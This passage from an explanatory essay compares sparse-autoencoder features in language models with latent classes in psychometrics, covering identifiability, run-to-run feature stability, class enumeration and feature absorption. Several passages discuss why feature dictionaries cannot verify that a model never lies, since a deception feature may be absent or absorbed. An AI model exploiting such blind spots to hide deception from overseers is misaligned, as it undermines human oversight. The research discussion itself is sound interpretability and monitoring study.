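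This last result differs from the survey of journal readers, where two questions weren't enough to determine two classes, because here the researcher assumes normal distributions. A normal distribution has a definite shape, so a mixture of two leaves a recognisable pattern even in a single measurement, whereas a yes/no answer has no shape to recognise.

There are two reasons for caution in applying the theorem to SAEs. First, ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce a high spark. A researcher could try to check the spark afterwards, but finding a high enough spark would rule out only other dictionaries that also have one, and a dictionary with a lower spark might still fit as well. Second, the theorem assumes that some model in the class fits the activations exactly. SAEs trained on language models always have some error, and Squires and Ravikumar leave open what happens when no model fits exactly.

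### What real activations may lack

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a result that allows for error. Spark is a poor guide once reconstruction is inexact, because two directions a thousandth of a degree apart count as independent, although swapping one for the other would barely change the reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues replace it with a condition on lengths:

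$$(1-\delta)\lVert f\rVert^2\le\lVert Df\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert f\rVert^2.$$

A high spark ensures that no code with few active features produces a zero vector, whereas this condition also prevents such a code from producing a vector much shorter or longer than itself. The condition only has to hold for the combined active features of any two inputs from the data, so it is far easier to estimate than the spark.

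If the data are varied enough, two SAEs that satisfy the condition and have a small error on practically every input must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, up to order and sign. The differences go to zero as the error does.

Real activations could violate each of these assumptions:

- **Small error.** On Pythia-160M, a small language model, standard TopK SAEs had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations that the researchers had rescaled to length one.
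- **Varied combinations.** For every feature, there must be some chance that two random inputs have that feature in common and no other. Suppose a model has a feature for chess and another for board games, and the chess feature is never active without the other. Two inputs that share the first then always share the second, and the assumption fails. Many human concepts are nested in this way.
- **Varied strengths.** Whenever a set of features is active, their strengths must vary independently enough to fill some volume. A feature that is either off or on at one fixed strength would break this assumption.

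After a conference had accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, with help from an AI model. They found that their original assumption about strengths was too weak. It required one varied batch of codes for each set of active features, but the proof needed the batch to stay varied even among inputs that also share a set of active features in the second SAE.

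Their experiments distinguish cases where the data don't determine one set of features from cases where training fails to find it. They generated artificial activations from 4,096 known directions and trained several SAEs on them from different random starting points. When they paired up the features of two standard TopK SAEs, the average cosine between pairs was only 0.61. On a typical input, the features active in both SAEs made up 11% of those active in either. A modified SAE, which allows negative strengths, penalises features that are nearly dependent, and computes each code in five steps instead of one, raised these figures to 0.999 and 99.7%. The data evidently did determine one set of features, which standard training had failed to find.

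On Pythia-160M, the same modified SAE had the lowest error of any version, but its runs agreed slightly less than those of the standard SAE. The standard SAE's paired features had an average cosine of 0.81, but the overlap between active sets was only 40%, or roughly 23 shared features when each SAE has 40 active. Two dictionaries can therefore be similar overall but describe the same token quite differently. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is again the cause, although they also consider that the SAEs may have been too small.

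### Identifiability conditions from psychometrics in a deep model

Another approach is to design a model so that its latent variables are identifiable from the start. Lee and Gu (2025), in *Deep Discrete Encoders*, do this by drawing on models from educational testing. The observed data form the bottom layer of their model. Above it are several layers of latent variables, each either on or off, with fewer variables in each higher layer. When they fitted the model to newsgroup posts, a latent variable they called "tech" sat above two narrower ones, "graphics" and "space", which influenced how often particular words appeared.

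Lee and Gu call a variable a pure child of a latent variable if it depends on that latent variable and no other in the layer above. Anchor variables play the same role in factor analysis. If every latent variable has at least three pure children, the parameters and the pattern of connections are unique up to renumbering within each layer. Even without pure children, the model is generically identifiable if the layer below can be split into three groups: two in which every latent variable can be paired with a different one of its children, and a third in which every latent variable has at least one child. As in Kruskal's theorem, identification relies on three separate sources of evidence.

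The proof works upward one layer at a time. Once the data determine the distribution of the lowest latent layer, that distribution can serve as data for the next layer. Stacking layers therefore need not destroy uniqueness, though the case of stacked factor models might suggest that it would. Even a researcher who knows all the parameters may still be unsure which latent variables are on for a particular document.

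None of this transfers directly to SAEs. The generic condition requires more than two observed variables for each latent one, so 768 activations could support at most 383 latent variables, far fewer than the thousands in an SAE. Researchers also fit Lee and Gu's model to data from scratch, and the theorem doesn't imply that an existing language model's activations have pure children or shrinking layers.

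### Training the same SAE more than once

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. To test directly whether activations determine one set of features, researchers can train again with a different seed and compare the features. Psychometricians would call this a test of reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements agree.

Features have no natural order, so researchers need a rule for deciding which ones correspond. They generally compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and accept a match at 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. Matches at 0.7 almost never happen by chance in a space of 512 dimensions, where two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.035.

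Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict version of the rule. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42%. When they trained nine such SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

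Some of the features without counterparts were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An automatic explanation of it scored 0.865 out of 1 for distinguishing texts that activated the feature from texts that didn't. The closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague explanation about short groups of characters.

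Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often the same feature appears in different SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 were active at a time. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. Just over half of the features (52%) reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but the share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

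When SAEs were trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights as a control, the share of stable features fell sharply. The stability in the original experiment must therefore come partly from what GPT-2 learned.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features lie in the same region of activation space from run to run, even though their individual directions change. The main axes of the unstable features in one SAE also account well for the unstable features in another. To show how this could happen, they built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, whereas features from the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. As in the example of three vectors in a plane, each run finds the same plane but divides it up differently.

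The evidence is weaker for GPT-2. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features occupy the equivalent of 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. That region is still large enough that an unstable feature could point in many directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared region as one mechanism, which may not explain every unstable feature.

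Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the number of active features. At each setting, they trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on the 512-dimensional activations of layer 3 of Pythia-70M. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs, by the decoder rule that Gerasimov and colleagues used. Of all features, 64% were stable with 64 active features, 56% with 128, and 3.4% with 256.

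Part of the collapse at 256 comes from the 69% of dictionary features that never became active. About 16% of the rest were stable, still far below the other settings. It may also matter that 256, half of 512, is the largest number of active features for which a spark guarantee is possible. Lim and colleagues don't test that explanation, and with so many dead features, the training may have gone wrong.

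They found that features with many close neighbours in their own dictionary came back more often across runs. They had expected isolated features to be more stable, on the theory that every run would have to find a direction that stood alone. Crowded features might simply be more likely to have some match in another SAE, right or wrong. But matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match showed almost no correlation. Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that a match is not just an arbitrary direction in a shared region. It is good evidence that the matches are real, but it is less informative about the unstable features, which Gerasimov and colleagues wanted to explain.

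### Why the percentages don't compare

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) also trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and got far lower figures.

| Study | Model | Features | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder | 42% |
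| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Any decoder match, averaged over 95 SAEs | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Any decoder match, in both other SAEs | 64% (64 active) |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Any decoder match | Under 10% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Under 2% |

Some of the differences arise because the studies count recurring features differently. Lim and colleagues counted a feature only if it recurred in both of two other runs. A feature that recurs in one run with probability $p$ recurs in both with probability $p^2$. If $p$ averages 0.75, then $p^2$ averages between 0.56 and 0.75. The GPT-2 SAEs would therefore have scored between 56% and 75% by this rule, a range that includes the 64% that Lim and colleagues found for Pythia-70M.

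Requiring the encoders to agree makes a large difference, as the last two rows show. Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether the pairing has to be one to one, and they got almost the same set of matched features with and without that requirement.

The gap between 64% and under 10% is harder to explain, because the model, layer and threshold are the same. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionary was twice as large, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between dictionaries falls as they get larger. The two teams also used different training code. Neither study isolates the cause, so a stability figure applies only to the training set-up that produced it and can't be generalized to all SAEs, or even to all SAEs trained on one model.

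The stability of features also depends on the SAE's design. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs with the older sparsity penalty were much more stable than TopK SAEs with about as many active features. With the older penalty, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but the SAEs accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Jedryszek and Crook raised agreement by penalising large weights. By the strict rule, the shared fraction of live features rose from under 2% to about 35%, and steering with a feature had the expected effect in 13.0% of trials instead of 6.3%. However, about 90% of the features died, and the steering figures cover only features for which an automatic explanation could be produced. Agreement can easily be raised by letting a dictionary explain less. For example, a dictionary containing only the direction along which activations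 vary most would come out the same every time but explain very little.

Most of these figures may also be too high. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Lim and colleagues warn that stability might not hold if the order changed.

Seeds may disagree because the activations don't determine one set of features, or because they do but training gets stuck at different imperfect solutions. Paulo and Belrose favour the second explanation, since the function that SAE training minimises has many local minima, and Nelson and colleagues show with artificial data that this can happen. The planes of Gerasimov and colleagues show that the first can happen too. Either explanation poses the same practical problem for someone naming a feature, because whether the feature is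 in the dictionary depends partly on the random seed.

SAE runs can agree with each other and still be wrong. SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. If the network does something else, every run may make the same mistake, and the runs will then agree on features that the network doesn't use.

### Can a decomposition be useful without being unique?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. This is reasonable. Postal districts and school districts divide the same city differently, and each division is useful for its own purpose.

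Nelson and colleagues regard identifiability as a "bare minimum" for some purposes. They argue that if interpretability is supposed to uncover a model's true mechanism, two SAEs that reveal different mechanisms can't both be right. This argument applies to any claim to have found the model's own units, but not to every statement about features, since both ways of writing (4, 4) as a sum are correct.

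Claims about a single direction are least affected when different SAEs find different features. Anthropic's researchers steered Claude with the sycophantic-praise feature, and what they learned about that direction would remain true even if no other SAE found it. The same applies to a claim that a direction predicts some property of new texts. Claims about a whole region can also hold if other SAEs find the same region but different directions within it.

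Claims about how much of a feature is present are weaker, because they depend on the rest of the dictionary. In the example with three vectors, the activation (4, 4) contains either 4 units of the feature (1, 0) or 1 unit. Explaining a model's answer by listing its most active features has the same weakness, and so does ablating a feature, which removes whatever amount the code assigns to it. The number of features is also unreliable evidence. Two features for flattery in one SAE don't show that the model has two kinds of flattery, since another run might divide the same plane into three features.

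Claims that a feature is absent are the hardest to support. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could verify that a model will never lie by listing all of its features. That would require a complete list, and a dictionary is incomplete if it lacks many features found by other runs. Even if no feature labelled "deception" is active during an answer, a second SAE might contain one that is.

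Researchers can do better by focusing on features that recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, built new SAEs from the most stable ones, and after brief further training got almost the same reconstruction quality as before. Identifying stable features may not require repeated training. Lim and colleagues used six statistics from a single run and could rank a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

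Ignoring the unstable features would be risky, though. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four unstable features for every stable one, but they measured the average effect over ordinary text. Unstable features tend to be rare, active on about 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. If a model seldom lies, a feature that matters only when it lies would also be rare, and removing it would barely change the average.

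## How is the number of latent classes chosen, and does it mean anything?

Researchers choose the number of features in an SAE before training. They also choose the number of classes in a latent class model. The identifiability theorems assume this number is known, so they can't be used to choose it. Instead, researchers fit models with different numbers of classes and compare them, which psychometricians call class enumeration.

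### Fitting one class, then two, then three

Researchers usually start with a single-class model, which treats all the answers as independent and so assumes there are no groups to find. They then add classes one at a time and record each model's likelihood $L$, the probability of the observed answers under the best parameter values.

An extra class can never lower the best likelihood, so a useful criterion has to charge for complexity. The most common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

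$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\ln L+k\ln N,$$

where $k$ is the number of free parameters and $N$ is the number of people. Lower is better. With five yes/no items, models with one to four classes have 5, 11, 17 and 23 parameters. Each new class adds $6\ln N$ to the BIC, or about 37 in a sample of 500, and is worth keeping only if it lowers $-2\ln L$ by more than that. The older Akaike information criterion (AIC) charges 2 per parameter whatever the sample size, which comes to 12 for the same class.

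*Coping with online racism* compared models with two to five classes, and the AIC and BIC were lowest at different numbers of classes. Each new class added six parameters. The third class lowered $-2\ln L$ by 50.57 and the fourth by 24.80. Both improvements exceed 12, the AIC's penalty for six parameters, so the AIC was still falling at four classes. The BIC was lowest at three. With these improvements, it would be lower at three classes than at two or four in any sample of between 63 and about 4,500 people.

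The researchers also used the bootstrap likelihood ratio test to check whether adding a class improved the fit more than chance would. To compare three classes with four, the analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted three-class model, fits both models to each, and counts how often the fourth class improves the fit at least as much as it did on the real data. This happened in about 31% of the simulations, so the fourth class could easily be noise. The figure for the third class was below 0.1%, so the researchers kept three classes.

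Researchers choose the number of classes partly by fit, but guidelines also recommend checking that the classes can be interpreted, and many advise against any class with fewer than 50 people or less than 5% of the sample. The purpose of the study can also matter. In *Exploring associations between early substance use and longitudinal socio-occupational functioning*, the researchers judged that three classes fitted their 446 young people best but kept two, partly because a division into early and late starters suited their question. The BIC, for which lower is better, didn't clearly support three either, since it fell from 5,782 with three classes to under 5,728 with four.

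### Why a good fit doesn't show that the classes exist

With enough classes, a latent class model can reproduce any table of categorical data. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, take this result from the statisticians David Dunson and Chuanhua Xing. For example, five yes/no items have 32 possible answer patterns. A model with 32 classes can give each pattern its own class, whose members always answer that way, so it can fit the data perfectly no matter what produced them.

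Researchers rarely use anything like 32 classes, but a small number can be just as misleading. In the earlier example, readers' probabilities of reading a journal were spread evenly from 0 to 1, with no distinct groups. If a survey asks these readers about five journals, a model with two classes comes close to the right distribution of answers. A model with three classes matches it exactly: 28% of people read each journal with probability 0.11, 44% with probability 0.5, and 28% with probability 0.89.

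If the sample matches the population's proportions, moving from two classes to three lowers $-2\ln L$ by about 0.029 per person. With 1,000 people the total reduction is 29, less than the added BIC penalty of 41, so the researcher reports two types of reader. With 2,000 people the reduction is 58 and the added penalty is 46, so the researcher reports three types, even though the population is the same and contains no types.

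Published analyses also tend to report more classes when their samples are larger. *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* (Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues, 2025) found a rank correlation of 0.41 between sample size and number of classes across 313 analyses. Some of the extra classes may be real, because rare classes are easier to detect in a larger sample.

One class of readers scores low on every journal, one scores medium and one scores high. Methodologists call this pattern the salsa effect, after mild, medium and hot salsa, and treat it as a warning that the model has divided a single scale into classes. There is no mention of the effect in any of the 313 analyses.

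### One group that looks like several

The best-known dispute about false classes concerns growth mixture models, which sort people by how they change over time. For example, a researcher might look for one class of children whose reading improves quickly and another whose reading improves slowly. The standard model assumes that starting levels and rates of change are normally distributed within each class.

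In 2003 the psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran simulated non-normal data from a single group, and models with several trajectory classes looked optimal. A normal curve is symmetric, so one normal class can't reproduce a long tail of high scores. Adding a smaller class with higher scores improves the fit by accounting for the tail.

*Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* (Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues, 2020) reused Bauer and Curran's growth model to simulate one group measured on five occasions. The average score started at 1.0 and rose by 0.8 each time. The researchers drew 500 samples for each combination of sample size and distribution, and fitted a one-class and a two-class model to each sample. The skewed scores had a skewness of 1.6 and a kurtosis of 4, which they regard as common in social science. The table shows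 how often the standard model led to the wrong choice of two classes.

| People | BIC, normal scores | BIC, skewed scores | Bootstrap test, normal scores | Bootstrap test, skewed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 32% | 3% | 2% |
| 200 | 9% | 15% | 3% | 4% |
| 800 | 3% | 41% | 3% | 41% |
| 3,200 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |

A larger sample makes the BIC more reliable when the scores are normal, but makes both methods worse when they are skewed, because it provides more evidence against a single normal class. That evidence is sound, but it is a mistake to conclude from it that there are two groups, because the scores come from one group that isn't normally distributed.

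In these simulations, the BIC practically never chose two classes when the model used the skew *t*, a flexible distribution that allows skewed classes. But every simulated population had one group, so the study doesn't show whether this model would find two groups when there are two. Guerra-Peña and colleagues also fitted reading scores from 3,856 American children. The BIC was lowest at four classes with the skew *t*, five with the normal distribution, and six with two other distributions. The BIC can't be trusted to pick the distribution either, because across all the models it was lowest for one of those with six classes.

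Bengt Muthén, who had developed much of the method, replied to Bauer and Curran that nobody should rely on fit alone. He said researchers should also check whether the classes agree with theory and whether they are related to variables outside the model, such as family background or later outcomes. This is good advice, but false classes can pass both checks. If a researcher cuts a continuum in two, anything correlated with the continuum will differ between the halves. The "heavy readers" in the smooth population would probably have larger vocabularies than the "light readers", as researchers would expect from any sensible theory.

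Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, would accept subtypes of a disorder only if they also predict later outcomes or response to treatment beyond what severity predicts. Subtypes that merely divide the severity scale would normally fail that test.

Size may also help identify false classes, which tend to be very small, according to *Nonnormality and a Small Latent Class in Growth Mixture Modeling*, a 2026 conference paper. But some real groups, such as children with unusual educational needs, are also very small, and a rule that discards every small class would lose them.

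### How researchers choose in practice

Sorgente and colleagues randomly sampled a tenth of the psychology papers from 2013 to early 2023 that mentioned latent class analysis, and recorded how each analysis arrived at its classes. The typical analysis compared five models and selected three or four classes.

Among the 279 analyses that reported which models they compared, only 60% included a one-class model, so the rest never tested the possibility that there were no groups. Just 11% gave a reason for not adding more classes.

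The BIC appeared in 77% of the analyses and the bootstrap test in 24%. Many also reported entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how certain the model's assignments of people to classes are. Methodologists warn against using entropy to choose the number of classes, since a model with the wrong number of classes can still assign people to them with high certainty, but almost half of the 195 analyses that reported it used it for that purpose.

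The researchers cited interpretability in 142 analyses but said what they meant by it or how they had judged it in only ten. It is therefore hard to tell whether the classes came from the data or whether the researchers kept adding and removing classes until they saw the types they expected.

Replication was rarer still. Researchers tested the model on a separate data set in four analyses, and split their sample to check one part against another in twelve, which together make up about 5% of the total. Only five analyses included their code. So few analyses checked for replication that we can't say how often published classes would reappear.

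Comparing studies on the same subject is a poor substitute. *Latent class/profile analysis in research on school bullying behavior patterns*, a review of 113 studies, found solutions with two to seven classes. Four was the most common, in 43% of studies, followed by three in 35%. The studies used different questions and different pupils, so two of them could find different numbers of classes and both be right about their own data. But the spread is evidence against the general claim that there are four kinds of pupil.

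### Classes or a continuum?

Choosing a number of latent classes assumes that classes exist. The alternative is a continuous trait, and we can't always distinguish the two from the correlations between items.

By the covariance formula from the journal survey, two classes give items $i$ and $j$ a covariance of $\pi(1-\pi)\Delta_i\Delta_j$. In a model with one continuous factor of variance one, the covariance is $\lambda_i\lambda_j$, where $\lambda_i$ is the item's weight. The two are equal whenever

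$$\lambda_i=\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}\,\Delta_i.$$

Two equally sized classes whose averages differ by 2 on every item produce exactly the same covariances as one factor with a weight of 1 on every item. Peter Molenaar and Alexander von Eye showed in 1994 that, in general, a model with $r$ classes implies the same covariances as some model with $r-1$ factors. A researcher who looks only at covariances can therefore describe the same data as three types of people or as two traits.

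The full distribution of scores holds more information. Gitta Lubke and Michael Neale (2006) simulated data from classes, continuous factors and mixtures of the two, then fitted all three kinds of model to the data. Comparing the fits usually identified the right kind, provided that the classes were far enough apart and had enough members. But when they fitted only class models to data from a continuous factor, they tended to find too many classes, and when they fitted only factor models to data from classes, they could find too many factors, because extra classes or factors can compensate for using the wrong kind of model. The success rate also somewhat overstates how well the comparison would work on real data, since the candidates always included the model that had produced the data, which can't be guaranteed outside a simulation.

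The truth may combine classes and dimensions, as in a factor mixture model, where people belong to classes but also differ by degree within them. *Probing the overarching continuum theory*, a study of children with autism or ADHD, notes that common procedures leave out such hybrids, so evidence for categories automatically counts against a dimension. *Exploring Sensory Subgroups in Typical Development and Autism Spectrum Development* adds that the question of how many subgroups a data set contains may be badly posed unless the groups are well separated.

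### Meehl's taxometric method

The psychologist Paul Meehl wanted a more direct test of whether a category, which he called a taxon, underlies a set of measurements. One of his procedures, MAXCOV, uses three indicators of a condition. The researcher groups people by intervals of the first indicator and computes the covariance of the other two within each group.

Suppose there are two groups whose averages differ by 2 on each indicator, and the indicators are unrelated within each group. In an interval where half the people belong to each group, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1. Where only 10% belong to one group, it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 0.36, and where everyone belongs to the same group, it is zero. The covariance therefore peaks in the interval where the groups are most evenly mixed. If the condition is a normally distributed trait, there is no such interval and the curve is roughly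 flat.

Curves from real data are noisy, and early researchers judged them by eye. Later researchers simulate categorical and dimensional data that resemble their own, then calculate which set of simulated curves the real curve matches better. The resulting index runs from 0 for a dimension to 1 for a category, and values near 0.5 are inconclusive.

Early studies using the method found many categories. *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2012) reviewed 311 findings from 177 articles and counted 38.9% as categorical, with far fewer in recent studies. A later meta-analysis, *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues), was limited to findings based on comparisons with simulated data, of which there were 317. Dimensional results outnumbered categorical ones five to one, and mental disorders were no more likely to look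 categorical than ordinary personality differences. Most conditions in adult psychopathology therefore seem to be matters of degree.

In October 2026, Toffalini and colleagues published a review of the evidence on conditions that begin in childhood, which found only 14 studies. All five that tested whether ADHD as a whole is a category concluded that it is a dimension, and both studies of language impairment concluded the same about that condition. The language results are less secure because the samples of about 600 may have included fewer than 60 affected children, although one of the studies got the same result after raising that number to about 100.

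Most studies of autism found a category, but they shared a weakness. Autism is rare in the general population, so the researchers had added people with a diagnosis or otherwise built their samples around diagnostic status. Across the review, 65% of analyses with this kind of sampling found a category, compared with 15% of the rest.

Toffalini and colleagues simulated such sampling using a single normally distributed trait with three indicators. They gave a diagnosis to the top 1% of people, then combined 1,000 people from the general population with 1,000 who had the diagnosis. The trait had no categories, but the median index over 1,000 repetitions was 0.88, and the lowest was 0.80. A mixture model also consistently favoured two groups. When all 2,000 people came from the general population, the median index fell to 0.47 and the mixture model favoured one group. The combined sample had appeared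 to contain two categories because it left out most of the people in between.

This doesn't show that autism is a dimension. One analysis of unaffected siblings, which Toffalini and colleagues consider relatively free of the problem, still supported a category. Rare genetic variants with large effects could also produce a real break in some cases. Toffalini and colleagues conclude that researchers need better samples before they can settle the question.

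The same caution applies to hidden variables in a network. If a researcher collects plainly honest and plainly deceptive texts and the activations form two clusters, the clusters may be separate only because the collection contains no half-truths.

### Real groups or useful approximations?

Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) describe two ways of interpreting the classes in trajectory models. On the realist reading, each class is a literal subpopulation that the model has found. On the other reading, people vary continuously, and the classes approximate that distribution as the bars of a histogram approximate a smooth curve. Each class is like a bar placed at the class's average, with its height set by the share of people in the class.

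On the second reading, the number of classes sets how finely the model divides the data. Three classes are better than two if the extra detail is useful, and a larger sample can justify more classes, just as it can justify more bins in a histogram. Sorgente and colleagues lean toward this reading. They hold that in practice there is no one true model, and that the most we can hope for is an approximation close enough to be useful.

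Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues use latent classes to estimate how many civilians died in the Kosovo war. Four lists contain 4,400 known deaths in total. The researchers model the overlap between the lists using up to ten classes, but they don't name the classes or claim that there were ten kinds of victim. Their estimate of unrecorded deaths comes from a separate, explicit assumption. The estimated total is 9,359 if they assume that two of the lists are independent of each other, and 14,071 if they instead assume that there is no interaction among all four lists at once. Readers can argue about which assumption is more plausible without believing that the classes are real groups.

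A low BIC is not enough to support the claim that latent classes are real, because, as Guerra-Peña and colleagues point out, researchers use the same statistics to choose the number of classes whether or not they make that claim. The claim would be stronger if the same classes appeared in new samples, with different questions and under different assumptions about the classes' shape, and if a continuous model had been fairly tested and fitted worse. Few of the analyses that Sorgente and colleagues reviewed come close to this standard.

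The approximate reading still allows practical decisions. Toffalini and colleagues note that the difficulties that come with ADHD increase steadily with symptom severity, with no sign of a threshold. A clinic can set a cut-off for treatment and justify it by the benefit to patients above it, without assuming that people just below it are of a different kind.

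## How do features change with the size and sparsity of the dictionary?

Before training an SAE, a researcher chooses how many features the dictionary will have and how many may be active at once. TopK SAEs fix the number of active features directly, while with a sparsity penalty the researcher sets it indirectly through the penalty's coefficient, λ. Papers usually report the average number of active features per token, called L0.

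Reconstruction error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, so it can't determine how large the dictionary should be. Likelihood can't determine the number of latent classes for the same reason, since it keeps improving as classes are added. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, doubling the size each time from 768 features to 98,304. The error fell at every step, from 2.72 to 1.14, while the number of active features stayed between 35 and 44.

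### Feature splitting

As a dictionary grows, one feature often becomes several. Leask and colleagues describe an early example in which one SAE had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters within base64. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate features for tokens starting with a capital L and with a lowercase l. This split does little harm, since anyone looking for the letter L can find both features.

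Splitting is more of a problem when the general feature disappears. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for full stops, commas and question marks. The model may still use the general category, but the dictionary now has no feature for it, and its direction appears only as a component of the three narrower ones.

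Large dictionaries can also merge unrelated concepts. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with room for nine features can instead give each combination its own feature, so only one has to be active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

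### Feature absorption

Suppose a model has two perpendicular unit directions, one for deception and one for lying. Every lie is a deception, but people can also deceive with true statements. The activation is the deception direction alone for a true but misleading statement, and the sum of the two directions for a lie. Here are two dictionaries that reconstruct both cases exactly.

| Input | Separate features | "Lying" carries both |
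|---|---|---|
| Misleading truth | "Deception" at 1, penalty λ | "Deception" at 1, penalty λ |
| Lie | "Deception" at 1 and "lying" at 1, penalty 2λ | "Lying" at 1.41, penalty 1.41λ |

In the second dictionary, the "lying" feature points halfway between the two original directions. This dictionary reconstructs lies just as accurately, but with a sparsity penalty that is 0.59λ lower on each one, or with one fewer active feature under a TopK limit. Training therefore favours a "deception" feature that is off whenever the model reads or tells a lie. The encoder can achieve this by setting its weights for "deception" to the deception direction minus the lying direction, which gives an activation of 1 on a misleading truth and 0 on a lie.

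Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It is hard to notice because a researcher who checks the texts that activate the "deception" feature will find only deceptive ones.

The main example comes from an SAE with about 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One feature was active on tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). It was inactive on "short", although a probe on the model's activations correctly classified "short" as starting with S. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Ablating this feature made the model worse at naming the first letter, but ablating it after removing its component along the probe's direction had no significant effect. So the "short" feature carried the information about the first letter.

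Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed part or where the general feature is only weakened. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as a sign that the information is absent.

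### Too few active features

A sparsity limit that is too tight distorts an SAE's features even when no concept contains another. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from five known directions, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. One direction tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE that was allowed two active features recovered all five directions. They then started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active features on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the features for the other four directions each gained a small component of the one they were correlated with. When the correlation was negative, the component was negative too.

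This happens because an SAE with too few active features has to leave something out, and it can reduce its average error by mixing correlated concepts into a single feature. If deception often appears with politics and rarely with recipes in the training texts, a "deception" feature might also contain a little of "politics" and a small negative amount of "recipe".

In a larger test with 50 directions, 11 of them present on average, an SAE limited to five active features had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAEs by their error at a given sparsity, and here that comparison would have led them to reject the correct dictionary. Allowing 18 active features also caused mixing, but many features were still correct, whereas none were with the limit of five.

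Nobody knows the right number of active features for a real model. As a guide, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine between pairs of features, since features that share components point in similar directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct number. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below roughly 200 active features, and simple classifiers built from a few features also worked best near 200. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features.

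I would not put much weight on the figure of 200 itself.

Chanin and colleagues got the cleanest first-letter features from Gemma when 25 to 50 features were active in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. With a limit of 750 active features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the limit was too loose for some features and still too tight for others, so a single setting may not suit a whole dictionary.

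### Are the features of a larger dictionary new?

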